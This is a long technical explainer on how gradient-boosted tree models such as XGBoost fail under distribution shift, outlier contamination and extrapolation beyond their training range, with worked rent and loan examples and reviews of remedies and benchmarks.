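# How gradient-boosted trees fail under distribution shift and outlier contamination

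## How boosted trees are fitted, and two ways the data can mislead them

Gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that predict a number or a probability by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known software packages for fitting them. People use these models mostly on tables in which each row is a record, such as a loan or a patient, one column holds the outcome, and each of the other columns holds one measured input.

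The data can mislead a boosted-tree model in two ways. The records it receives in use may differ from the training records, which is called distribution shift. Some of the training records may also be wrong or come from a different process than the one of interest, which statisticians call contamination. How much harm either does depends on how the trees are fitted, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

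### One tree, then many

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres or within a kilometre of a station. The answers place each record in an end region, called a leaf, and every record in the same leaf gets the same constant, the leaf value. The tests divide the space of possible inputs into non-overlapping boxes that cover all of it, including the parts with no training records. A graph of the prediction looks like a staircase, flat inside each box with a jump at each border.

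One small tree predicts crudely. Boosting adds many of them:

F(x) = F₀ + η × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)]

Here x stands for the inputs of a record, F₀ is a starting constant (usually the average outcome), and f₁ to f_K are the K trees, each of which contributes the value of the leaf that x falls into. Each new tree is multiplied by the step size η, a number such as 0.1, before it is added, which is called shrinkage. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) compared step sizes on 5,000 simulated noisy records with ten inputs. Without shrinkage, the best model had 15 trees and 0.48 times the error of the best single constant. With a step size of 0.125, the best model had 146 trees and 0.32 times the constant's error. Friedman could not explain why small steps helped so much.

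### Boosting as descent on a loss

A loss function defines the error to be corrected by giving the penalty for predicting F when the true outcome is y. Three losses cover most uses. Squared loss, ½(y − F)², is the usual choice for numerical outcomes. Absolute loss is |y − F|. Logistic loss is for yes-or-no outcomes coded 1 and 0. In this case, F is the logarithm of the odds that the outcome is 1, and the model converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The penalty is −ln p if the outcome was 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it was 0.

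The constant that minimizes total squared loss on a set of numbers is their mean, and the constant that minimizes total absolute loss is their median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29 and their median is 6.28. If someone writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean rises to 17.65, while the median is still 6.28. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad records that can move it arbitrarily far. This is about one half for the median, but a single bad record is enough for the mean. Some losses are compromises between squared and absolute loss, such as the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones.

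Friedman recast boosting as gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which it falls fastest. The total loss depends on the current predictions for the training records, so each record has a gradient, the first derivative of its loss with respect to its own prediction. Plain gradient descent would move every prediction a little way against its gradient, which would improve the fit on the training records but give no rule for predicting new ones. Friedman therefore fits a small tree to the negative gradients, which spreads the correction over whole regions of the input space, and then recomputes the best constant for each leaf. Under squared loss the negative gradient is y − F, the current error, so the next tree is fitted to the errors themselves.

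| Loss | Gradient of a record | Hessian of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | F − y | 1 |
| Absolute | +1 if F is too high, −1 if too low | 0 |
| Logistic | p − y | p(1 − p) |

The last column holds the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, use it to set the size of each step. Suppose a leaf contains some set of records and will add a constant w to all their predictions. Let G be the sum of their gradients and H the sum of their Hessians. A parabola, G·w + ½H·w², then approximates the change in their total loss. Chen and Guestrin add a penalty of ½λw² against large leaf values. The lowest point of the resulting curve is the leaf value:

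w = −G / (H + λ)

At that point the penalised loss is lower by ½G²/(H + λ) than if the leaf had added nothing. The same quantity decides where the tree should cut. A cut turns one group of records into a left group and a right group, and its worth is the saving from the two new leaves minus the saving from the old one:

gain = ½ × [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

The subscripts mark the left and right groups, and γ is a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. The algorithm computes this gain for the candidate cuts on every input, makes the cut with the largest gain, and repeats the search within each resulting group until the tree reaches its depth limit or no cut has a positive gain. It never revises an earlier cut. By default, XGBoost uses squared loss, a step size of 0.3, λ = 1, γ = 0 and a depth limit of six. It first sorts each numerical input into at most 256 bins so it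 only has to try cuts between bins.

This method does not suit absolute loss because the Hessian is zero, leaving only λ in the denominator. Friedman's version sets each leaf to the median of the current errors in it, while XGBoost optimises a smooth approximation of the loss.

### One round by hand

This example applies the rules to six flats, predicting monthly rent in hundreds of euros from size alone. The average rent is 10, so F₀ = 10. We use squared loss with λ = 1, γ = 0, and a step size of 0.1, and each tree makes a single split.

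| Size (m²) | Rent | First prediction | Gradient (F − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| 40 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 50 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| 70 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| 80 | 13 | 10 | −3 |
| 90 | 14 | 10 | −4 |

There are five places to cut. For the middle cut, at 60 square metres, the left group has G = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and H = 3, so its term is 81/(3 + 1) = 20.25. The right group's gradients sum to −9, so it has the same term. The gradients cancel in the unsplit leaf, so its term is zero and the gain is half the sum of the two groups' terms, or 20.25. This is the largest gain of the five, since cutting between 40 and 50 gives 13.07, splitting off the smallest flat gives 5.33, and the two cuts on the other side give the same two values by symmetry.

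The left leaf value is −9/(3 + 1) = −2.25, and the right one is +2.25. The average error on each side was 3, so the penalty reduces each correction by a quarter. The reduction is this large only because each leaf has just three flats. With 300 flats on each side and the same average error, the leaf values would be ±2.99. Shrinkage then multiplies the ±2.25 by a tenth, so the new predictions are 9.775 for the three small flats and 10.225 for the three large ones, or €977.50 and €1,022.50.

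That first step is small, and the next round starts from the errors it left (−3.775 for the smallest flat, and so on). The first thirteen trees all cut at 60 square metres. Together they remove most of the difference between small and large flats from the errors, so the fourteenth tree cuts elsewhere, separating flats within one of the groups.

A yes-or-no outcome changes only the inputs to the formula. For example, if a leaf holds three loans, two of which defaulted, and the current predicted probability of default is 0.5 for each, the gradients are −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. They sum to −0.5, and the Hessians sum to 0.75. The leaf value is 0.5/1.75 = 0.29 on the log-odds scale, and a full step would raise the predicted probability to 0.57.

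### When the data in use differ

The fitting procedure uses only the training data. Let p be the distribution that produced those data and q the distribution that produces the records on which the model is used. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions of three ways p and q can differ. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (q(x) ≠ p(x)), but the relation of outcome to inputs does not (q(y|x) = p(y|x)). In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes (q(y) ≠ p(y)), but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not (q(x|y) = p(x|y)). In concept shift, the relation of outcome to inputs changes (q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x)), but the distribution of inputs does not (q(x) = p(x)).

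A lender's model shows how these differ. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 loans, 750 to salaried borrowers, of whom 4% defaulted, and 250 to self-employed borrowers, of whom 20% did. That is 80 defaults, an overall rate of 8%. When the lender uses the model, it finds that 12% of borrowers default. At least three things could explain the difference.

| | Self-employed share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Default rate, all |
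|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training file | 25% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Label shift | 27% | 6.1% | 28.2% | 12% |
| Concept shift | 25% | 9.3% | 20% | 12% |

In the covariate shift example, the lender has advertised to the self-employed, who now make up half the borrowers. Each group defaults at the same rate as before, so a model that had learned both rates correctly is still correct.

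For label shift, suppose that 12% of the lender's loans had defaulted all along, but whoever compiled the training file had left out more than a third of the defaulted loans at random. Defaulters are the same sort of people in the file as in use, and so are borrowers who repay, but the proportions of the two differ. The default rate within each group of borrowers therefore also changes, because the odds of default are higher in use than in the file by the same factor (here 1.57) for everybody.

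Under concept shift, the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. For example, after a large local employer closes, salaried borrowers begin to default at 9.3%, while the default rate among the self-employed stays the same. The 4% rate that the model learned for salaried borrowers is now wrong, even though incoming applications look the same as before.

So a lender cannot tell from the overall default rate which of these has happened. The mix of applicants helps identify covariate shift, but identifying the other two requires default rates for each group, which are available only after the loans have run for a while. Knowing what causes what can narrow the possibilities earlier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, note that label shift suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes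 symptoms, and covariate shift suits those in which the inputs cause the outcome. A borrower's income and debts plausibly help to cause a default, so covariate shift is a reasonable first guess in lending, though it could be wrong.

The clean cases are also idealisations. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) hold that nearly every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three. They also use the names more loosely, counting any change in the frequency of outcomes as label shift. By that usage, the lender's advertising campaign caused label shift too, because it raised the default rate from 8% to 12%. Claims about "label shift" in this literature may therefore use either the strict or the looser meaning.

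### When the training data are bad

The vocabulary for contamination comes from linear regression. Rousseeuw and Hubert sort records by how far their inputs lie from the bulk of the inputs and how far their outcomes lie from a line fitted so that outliers have little effect on it. Most records are ordinary on both measures. The other kinds can be illustrated by adding records to the six flats, whose rents follow a line that rises by about €14 per square metre.

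- A vertical outlier has ordinary inputs and an extreme outcome, such as a flat of 40 square metres with a rent of €7,000 because someone typed an extra zero.
- A good leverage point has extreme inputs and an outcome that follows the true relation. A flat of 200 square metres at €3,000 is one, and it is valuable, as the only evidence about large flats.
- A bad leverage point has extreme inputs and an outcome that does not follow the relation. If a flat of 30 square metres enters the table as 300, still at €600, the line would put its rent at about €4,400.

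Outliers can distort a fit even when every measurement is correct. Rousseeuw and Hubert's example is a cluster of 47 stars, in most of which hotter stars are brighter. Four giant stars, cool and very bright, pull the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes the wrong way. The giants were measured correctly but belong to a different population. Because the line has moved towards them, its errors on them are no larger than its errors on some ordinary stars, so a check for large errors would miss them.

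In classification, the corresponding problem is label noise, meaning wrong class labels in the training data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation and failing sensors among its causes, and adds that in areas such as finance and security someone may corrupt the data on purpose. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three patterns. Noise "completely at random" flips every label with the same probability. Noise "at random", despite its name, depends on the true class, as when clerks record defaulted loans as repaid more often than the reverse. Noise "not at random" also depends on the inputs, so the errors are concentrated in one part of the table, perhaps among loans from a single careless branch.

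Even the mildest of these can make the labels of a rare class unreliable. If 5% of the labels in the lender's file are flipped at random, about 46 of the 920 repaid loans are recorded as defaults, alongside 76 true defaults, so more than a third of the recorded defaults are wrong.

### Two problems that overlap

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use, while contamination is the presence of bad records in the training data. Contamination can make a model fail even when the world has not changed since training, and a model fitted to clean data can still fail under shift. Strictly speaking, contamination is a kind of shift, since a training file with 5% bad records has a different distribution from the clean data met later. But the remedy for contamination is to discount part of the training data, whereas under shift the training records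 may be good but come from the wrong place or year.

Removing an outlier can lead to covariate shift. If an analyst deletes the 200-square-metre flat from the training data, no flat above 90 square metres remains, so the next large flat will fall outside the range the model was trained on.

### Where boosted trees are used

Chen and Guestrin list spam filtering, advertising, fraud detection and particle physics as fields that rely on this kind of machine learning. They report that XGBoost was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of the competition site Kaggle. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) counts XGBoost among the best-performing models for credit scoring. Loan applicants change from year to year, and a model's errors affect people who wanted a loan.

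Boosted trees have long had a reputation for coping with messy data. Friedman introduced them as "especially appropriate for mining less than clean data". A quarter of a century later, Aragón Mladosich and Croux (2026) found in *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* that both vertical outliers and leverage points can distort XGBoost's fit under its default squared loss. Gardner and colleagues tested carefully tuned boosted trees under distribution shift, using the task of predicting repayment of home-equity credit lines. Accuracy fell by 22.58 percentage points when the model was applied to borrowers whose externally estimated risk differed from that of the training borrowers.

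## What boosted trees predict outside the range of their training data

The six flats in the worked example measure between 30 and 90 square metres. A boosted model fitted to them still predicts a rent for a flat of 200 square metres, because its boxes cover every possible size, and that rent is the same as for a flat of 90.

### Why the prediction stops changing

Every test on a numerical input compares it with a threshold, and the fitting algorithm places each threshold between values that occur in the training data. All the thresholds for an input therefore lie inside its training range. Once an input is above its largest threshold, raising it further while the other inputs stay fixed doesn't change the result of any test. The record stays in the same leaf of every tree, so the sum of the leaf values, and therefore the prediction, doesn't change. The same is true when an input falls further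 below its smallest threshold.

For the flats, the possible cuts are at 35, 45, 60, 75 and 85 square metres. After enough rounds, the model reproduces the six training rents almost exactly, and it predicts €1,400, the rent of the largest training flat, for every flat above 85 square metres.

| Size (m²) | Rent if the trend continues | Boosted prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | €1,429 | €1,400 | −€29 |
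| 120 | €1,857 | €1,400 | −€457 |
| 200 | €3,000 | €1,400 | −€1,600 |
| 300 | €4,429 | €1,400 | −€3,029 |

The shortfall grows by about €14 with each extra square metre. More rounds or deeper trees do not reduce it, because neither can put a cut above 90 square metres. Adding thousands more flats of ordinary size to the training data would not reduce it either.

Once a model is in use, new dates always fall outside its training range. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) points out that a tree given the calendar year as an input puts later years in the same leaf as the last training years. If rents or failure rates rise every year, the model's predictions fall further below the actual values each year.

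A frozen prediction can also be too high. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) used XGBoost to set alarm thresholds for a phone network. On the most stressful day in the test data, one input reached 15.3, against a training maximum of 7.5, and the estimated thresholds were far too high. The R² was −12.46 for one target and −113.44 for another. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test outcomes, and negative for worse ones. The study attributes the errors to extrapolation, which is plausible, though R² can also become very negative when the test outcomes barely vary.

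Outside the training range, prediction intervals stop changing, just as the prediction does. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) includes a task of predicting the heating load of buildings, which rises with the area of glass. The test buildings all had the one glazing level above the training range, and intervals from a LightGBM model contained the true value for only 2% of them. Conformal calibration, which adjusts intervals according to the errors on held-out records, did not fix this, because the held-out records came from inside the range, where the intervals were in the right place.

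### Predictions above the largest training outcome

A random forest can never predict more than the largest outcome in its training data, but many people assume the same of every tree model. A forest grows many trees separately, usually on random resamples of the training data, and averages their predictions. Each leaf value is an average of training outcomes, so neither a leaf value nor an average of leaf values can exceed the largest outcome.

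A boosted model can predict a value above the largest training outcome because it sums the corrections from its trees. Three training records are enough to show this. Suppose each record is a flat with two yes-or-no inputs, a balcony and a parking space, and the outcome is the extra rent compared with a flat that has neither, in hundreds of euros. The outcome is 0 for the flat with neither, 1 for the flat with only a balcony, and 1 for the flat with only parking. No training flat has both.

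Each tree in the model is a stump, which has a single split. The model uses a step size of 1 and no penalty on leaf values, so each leaf value is the average error in the leaf. The starting value is the average outcome, 2/3.

| | Neither (0,0) | Balcony only (1,0) | Parking only (0,1) | Both (1,1), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Starting value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
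| After stump 1 (balcony) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After stump 2 (parking) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| After stump 3 (balcony) | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 1.75 |

The two inputs tie for the first split, and in this example the algorithm splits on the balcony. The two flats without a balcony have errors of −2/3 and +1/3, so their leaf value is −1/6, while the flat with a balcony gets +1/3. The second stump splits on parking. The two flats without parking now have errors of −1/2 and 0, so their leaf value is −1/4, while the flat with parking gets +1/2. A flat with both amenities gets the higher correction from each stump, so its prediction is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5, which is 50% higher than the largest outcome in the training data.

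Each further round halves the remaining distance between the prediction and 2. A stump uses only one input, so a sum of stumps adds one amount for the balcony and another for the parking space. The prediction for a flat with both therefore equals the prediction for balcony only, plus the one for parking only, minus the one for neither. Once the model fits the three training flats, this is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A smaller step size or a penalty on leaf values increases the number of rounds needed but doesn't change the end point.

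Whether a prediction of 2 is wrong depends on the housing market. If a balcony and a parking space are each worth €100 to a tenant regardless of the other, 2 is correct and a random forest, which cannot predict above 1, is wrong. If tenants will pay at most €100 extra for a nicer flat, 2 is too high. The training data are consistent with both cases. The prediction also depends on tree depth. A tree with two splits can give each training flat its own leaf. The flat with both amenities then shares a leaf with one of these flats and gets a prediction of 1.

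The upper limit that does hold for every boosted model is the starting value plus the largest contribution of each tree:

F(x) ≤ F₀ + η × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K)

Here m₁ to m_K are the largest leaf values in the K trees. In the example, the limit after two rounds is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the prediction for the unseen flat reaches it. In a model with hundreds of trees, usually no record falls into the leaf with the largest value in every tree, so the limit can be far above anything the model predicts.

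A flat of 200 square metres has an input outside the training range, while a flat with a balcony and parking is new only in its combination of inputs. The model gives the same prediction for an input outside the range as for one at the edge, so leaving the range cannot by itself raise the prediction. When size is the only input, the flat at the edge is in the training data, and the prediction is its fitted value. With several inputs, the record may still be a new combination after we move it back to the edge, and the prediction can then be above or below every training outcome.

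### How far below the truth the predictions fall

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, fitted one boosted model to the monthly sales figures of many separate buyers or products, using past values as inputs, and then used it to forecast the grand total. They note that a boosted sum is not strictly capped at the largest training outcome, but in 48 fits on simulated data the highest prediction for the total was 0.95 times that outcome. Predictions had little chance to exceed it here because the inputs were all similar measures of recent sales. The total was high on all of them, so the trees handled it much like the largest single series.

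If predictions stay below the largest training outcome c and the true total is A, the relative error is at least 1 − c/A. When the total was 1.15 times the largest series, this minimum was 13% and the measured error was 34%. When it was twice the largest series, the minimum was 50% and the measured error was 59%. The errors exceed the minimum because the outermost leaves average several records, most of which are smaller than the largest. On M5, a public set of retail sales data from a forecasting competition, the total was 113 times the largest series and the forecast was too low by a factor of 496. Islam and Mohammed tried up to 3,000 rounds, trees up to twelve levels deep, longer histories and additional inputs, but the forecasts of the total were still far too low.

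### TabularMath

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that mostly tests new combinations of familiar input values. It uses 114 mathematics problems, 100 from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 14 from AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. A language model turned each problem into a program with variable inputs, and running the program on 2,048 sets of inputs produced a table. One illustration in the paper computes a final price from a list price, a discount and a tax rate. The outcomes contain no noise, so a method that found the rule could answer every query exactly.

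Most of their results use 128 rows per table. They sorted these rows by outcome, trained on the lowest 102 and used the highest 26 as queries. In the GSM8K tables, 96.2% of the queries had an outcome above every training outcome, but 82.3% of them had every main input within its training range. This can happen because a high final price, for example, can come from a fairly high list price and a low discount that each occur in the training rows, but not together. For comparison, they also split the 128 rows at random.

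The benchmark scores models on accuracy, the percentage of predictions that round to the correct whole number, and on R², shown here as the median over the 100 GSM8K tables. TabM and RealMLP are neural networks. TabPFN v2.5 is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new table using that table's training rows as context. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the numbers.

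| Method | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, highest outcomes (OOD) | Median R², highest outcomes (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| LightGBM | 5.2% | 0.2% | −3.35 |
| CatBoost | 4.9% | 0.0% | −5.22 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| TabM | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| RealMLP | 4.0% | 0.3% | −4.35 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Polynomial regression (degree 2) | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
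| Symbolic regression | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Always the largest training outcome | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

R² is more informative than accuracy for the boosted models, since they rarely predict the exact number even on the random split. XGBoost's median R² was 0.82 on the random split and −4.06 on the highest outcomes. All three boosted models did worse than always guessing the largest training outcome, which suggests that their predictions were mostly well below it.

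Cheng and colleagues' explanation for this, that tree ensembles cannot output a value above the largest training target, is correct for the random forest but not for boosted sums in general, as the example with the balcony and parking space shows. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost could in principle have predicted higher values on these tables, but the scores show that their predictions were not nearly high enough.

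More data helped only a little. With 2,048 rows per table, XGBoost's accuracy rose to 24.0% on the random split but only to 0.4% on the highest outcomes, where its median R² was still −1.48. Using a neural network did not reliably fix the problem. With 128 rows, RealMLP did about as badly as the trees, and TabM needed 512 rows to reach a positive median R². TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend much better but seldom gave the exact answer, and its median R² fell to 0.28 with 2,048 rows.

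The formula-based methods succeeded on most GSM8K tables, so the training rows of those tables contained enough information to find the rule. But these tables have no noise and many follow short arithmetic rules, which is ideal for fitting formulas, so polynomial regression could still be unsafe for predicting rents. On the harder AIME tables, polynomial regression got 12.7% of the high-outcome queries right and symbolic regression 15.7%. Cheng and colleagues also ran the tabular methods with fixed settings. Tuning might have changed some of the numbers, but the trees' predictions would still have been flat outside the training range.

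### Removing the trend first

The simplest remedy is to fit the trend with another model and then fit boosted trees to its errors. A straight line fitted to the six flats rises by €14.29 per square metre and is off by less than €60 for each rent. Adding the trees' prediction to the line's gives €2,971 for 200 square metres, which is €3,000 from the line minus €29 from the outermost leaf.

Far from the data, the prediction now depends entirely on the line, so it will be much too high if rents level off above 120 square metres. The line is also sensitive to bad leverage points. If the 30-square-metre flat were mistyped as 300, the line would slope slightly downwards and predict a rent of about €860 for a flat of 200 square metres.

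Islam and Mohammed tested two ways to do this in forecasting without fitting a line. Scaling divides each series by its own average before fitting and multiplies the forecast by that average, which puts a small shop and a national total on the same scale. Seasonal differencing predicts the change since the same month of the previous year and adds it to that month's value. For one-month-ahead forecasts of the M5 total, the error was 99.8% without either method, 8.2% with scaling and 10.0% with differencing. When the model used its own forecasts as inputs for later months, the error with scaling rose to 17.9%, while the error with differencing stayed at 10.0%.

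Scaling needs some history from which to compute an average, so it does not work for a brand-new series. Differencing needs the value from a year ago. If the model predicts the ratio to last year's value instead of the difference, small errors compound, and on one dataset the forecasts diverged. The remedies prevented a collapse, but Islam and Mohammed also found that the corrected models were only about as accurate for totals as repeating last year's figure. The remedies are still worthwhile if the same model must also forecast the individual series, where it is more useful.

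### Straight lines in the leaves

Another option is to replace the constant in each leaf with a small linear regression, which makes the tree a linear model tree. The prediction can then keep rising or falling beyond the last cut. If one leaf contains the three large flats, at 70, 80 and 90 square metres, their rents of €1,200, €1,300 and €1,400 give a slope of €10 per square metre. The prediction for 200 square metres is then €2,500, which is €500 below the trend but much closer to it than €1,400.

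Fitting a regression in every leaf takes more computation than taking an average. *Gradient Boosting With Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (2018) reduces this computation by limiting the number of inputs in each regression and adding them step by step as the tree grows. In its experiments, boosting with linear leaves converged in fewer rounds. LightGBM also has a linear-leaf option.

The larger problem is that the regression in a leaf may be fitted to very few records. Suppose the flat of 90 square metres has an unusually low but correctly recorded rent of €1,000. The line fitted to the three large flats then falls by €10 per square metre and predicts a rent of minus €33 for 200 square metres.

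Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, found the same thing in real data on professors' salaries at 694 American colleges. They fitted curves as well as lines in the leaves, and in several leaves one or two unusual colleges determined the shape of the fit at the end of the range. The records were correct, so deleting those colleges would have been wrong. Two of them were large public institutions, which typically do not pay very high salaries.

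Their answer was to limit the predictions, and they tried four ways of doing so:

- keep the prediction within the range of training outcomes in the leaf;
- allow it to go beyond that range by a tenth of the range's width on each side;
- keep it within the range of outcomes in the whole training set;
- move any input outside the leaf's training range back to the nearest edge before predicting.

On 52 datasets, these limits seldom increased the average squared error, and never by more than about 2%. They helped most with the flexible cubic curves. Loh and colleagues also proved that if the true relation is linear, the harm from limiting predictions vanishes as the training set grows. The proof assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the training data, so with enough data they rarely fall far outside its range. This assumption fails under distribution shift. The limits also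 remove much of the benefit of linear leaves. If the prediction cannot exceed the highest rent in the training data, the model again predicts €1,400 for the flat of 200 square metres.

*Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) adds two truncation steps to its algorithm to prevent large extrapolation errors. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), by contrast, aims to extrapolate. It modifies a random forest by fitting linear regressions in the leaves and choosing the cut points at random between neighbouring records, so that the trend in well-populated regions continues beyond them.

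LightGBM's linear leaves did not reliably fix the problem in Islam and Mohammed's sales forecasts. The error for the total stayed at 99.9% with absolute loss. With squared loss and the best penalty setting, it averaged 38% but ranged from 12% to 70% across three runs that differed only in their random seed.

There is also a case for keeping constant extrapolation. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) notes that linear models may diverge under shift, whereas tree ensembles behave conservatively and keep predictions within the range of observed values. In boosted trees, however, new combinations of inputs can push the sum of the trees' outputs outside that range. Even so, predicting a high but familiar blood pressure for an extreme patient is often less dangerous than predicting an impossible one.

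*Extrapolated Random Tree for Regression* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that makes predictions more accurate inside the range of the training data. It averages the outcomes in a box around the query, repeats this with smaller and smaller boxes, and extrapolates the averages to a box of size zero. This smooths out the steps of an ordinary tree. The theory assumes that the training data cover the whole space of possible inputs, so it does not apply to a flat of 200 square metres.

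### Gaussian processes in the leaves

In *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, Wang, He and Hahn (2022) attach a Gaussian process to each leaf of a BART model. BART is a sum of trees, like a boosted model, but it draws many versions of the trees from a probability distribution instead of fitting one sequence by gradient descent. The method uses the ordinary leaf value when a query falls inside the range of the training records in its leaf, and the Gaussian process when it falls outside. The Gaussian process predicts from nearby training records, giving closer ones more weight, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

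A test of the method used simulated data with ten inputs and 200 training records. The test inputs were spread 1.5 times as widely as the training inputs, so about half the test records were outside the training range. For these records, the method had the lowest error of the methods compared, and its 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the true values. The intervals were slightly wider than those of the plain model. Running time grew almost in proportion to the amount of data.

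The improvement in the prediction fades far from the training data. Wang and colleagues give each Gaussian process the leaf value as its mean, so the prediction returns to the tree's constant as the distance grows. The interval remains wider, so the user can at least see that the prediction is uncertain.

Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, use a gradual transition in a single tree whose splits can combine several inputs. They measure the distance d between a query and the centre of the leaf's training inputs, relative to the spread of those inputs, and compute a weight:

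w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − τ)/T))

The prediction is (1 − w) times the leaf's average outcome plus w times the Gaussian process prediction. The weight w is near 0 close to the centre and near 1 far from it, and the settings τ and T control where and how abruptly it changes. They report substantial gains on extrapolation tasks over the same tree with constant leaves. Their model is a single tree and Wang and colleagues use BART, so neither result shows how well the idea would work in XGBoost.

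The analyst still has to choose how quickly a training record's influence fades with distance. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* found that the choice that scored best on held-out data from the training range was not the one that behaved well beyond it. Trend lines and linear leaves have the same problem. Holding out the largest flats instead of a random selection is a better test, but it only measures how well the model extends from 70 square metres to 90, and the flat in question may have 200.

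## What a boosted model's confidence means where it has no data

For a yes-or-no outcome, a boosted model predicts a constant probability beyond its training range. A lender who reads "2% chance of default" cannot tell from the number whether the model was trained on thousands of similar loans or on none.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because records with the same inputs have different outcomes, as when some near-identical borrowers default and others repay. It can also be uncertain because the training data contain too few such borrowers to show how often they default. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) calls the first kind data uncertainty and the second knowledge uncertainty. Other writers call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More records of the same kind reduce knowledge uncertainty but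 not data uncertainty.

A high default rate and a lack of data call for different responses. If 20% of self-employed borrowers default, the lender can charge them a higher interest rate. If the training file contains no self-employed borrowers, a higher interest rate is only a guess, and it makes more sense to have a person review the application.

A boosted classifier gives one probability per record, which can express at most data uncertainty. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* that this holds for any single model that outputs probabilities, because it predicts one distribution of outcomes without indicating how well the data support it. The probability is also only an estimate of data uncertainty, and without nearby records there is nothing to estimate it from.

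### The same probability at €120,000 and at €10 million

Suppose the lender's training loans went to people with incomes up to €100,000. Income is the only input, and the highest cut in any tree is at €80,000. Of the 200 loans above that cut, 4 defaulted, so after enough rounds the model predicts 2% there. Applicants with recorded incomes of €90,000, €120,000 and €10 million all fall into the same leaves and get the same 2%, even though the €10 million may be a typing error or belong to a very unusual customer.

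A leaf value does not show how many records it was computed from. For example, two groups of loans might both have a default rate of 2%, with 50 loans in one and 5,000 in the other, and the model might start by predicting 8% for both. In the small group, the gradients sum to 50 × 0.08 − 1 = 3 and the Hessians to 50 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 3.68. With λ = 1, the first leaf value is −3/4.68 = −0.64. In the large group it is −300/369 = −0.81. The penalty shrinks the small group's first correction more, but later trees make up the difference, and both predictions end up at 2%. If training stops early, the small group's prediction stays a little closer to 8%, and it looks the same as a prediction for a group with a slightly higher default rate.

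XGBoost and LightGBM save a record count or a sum of Hessians for each leaf but do not use it when predicting. Using it would not help here, because an outermost leaf has no outer boundary and can contain many records without any being near the applicant. The leaf for an income of €10 million contains 200 training loans, but all of them went to people earning less than €100,000.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested whether a model's predicted probabilities can be used to detect records from a class missing from its training data. They left out one class at a time and measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random record from the missing class gets a higher score than a random record from a familiar class. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On four tables, XGBoost scored between 0.50 and 0.57 and CatBoost between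 0.37 and 0.51. Neural networks ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, so the weakness is not limited to trees.

### Probabilities that become more extreme with distance

Many neural networks are ReLU networks, built from units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of these networks grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data in almost every direction.

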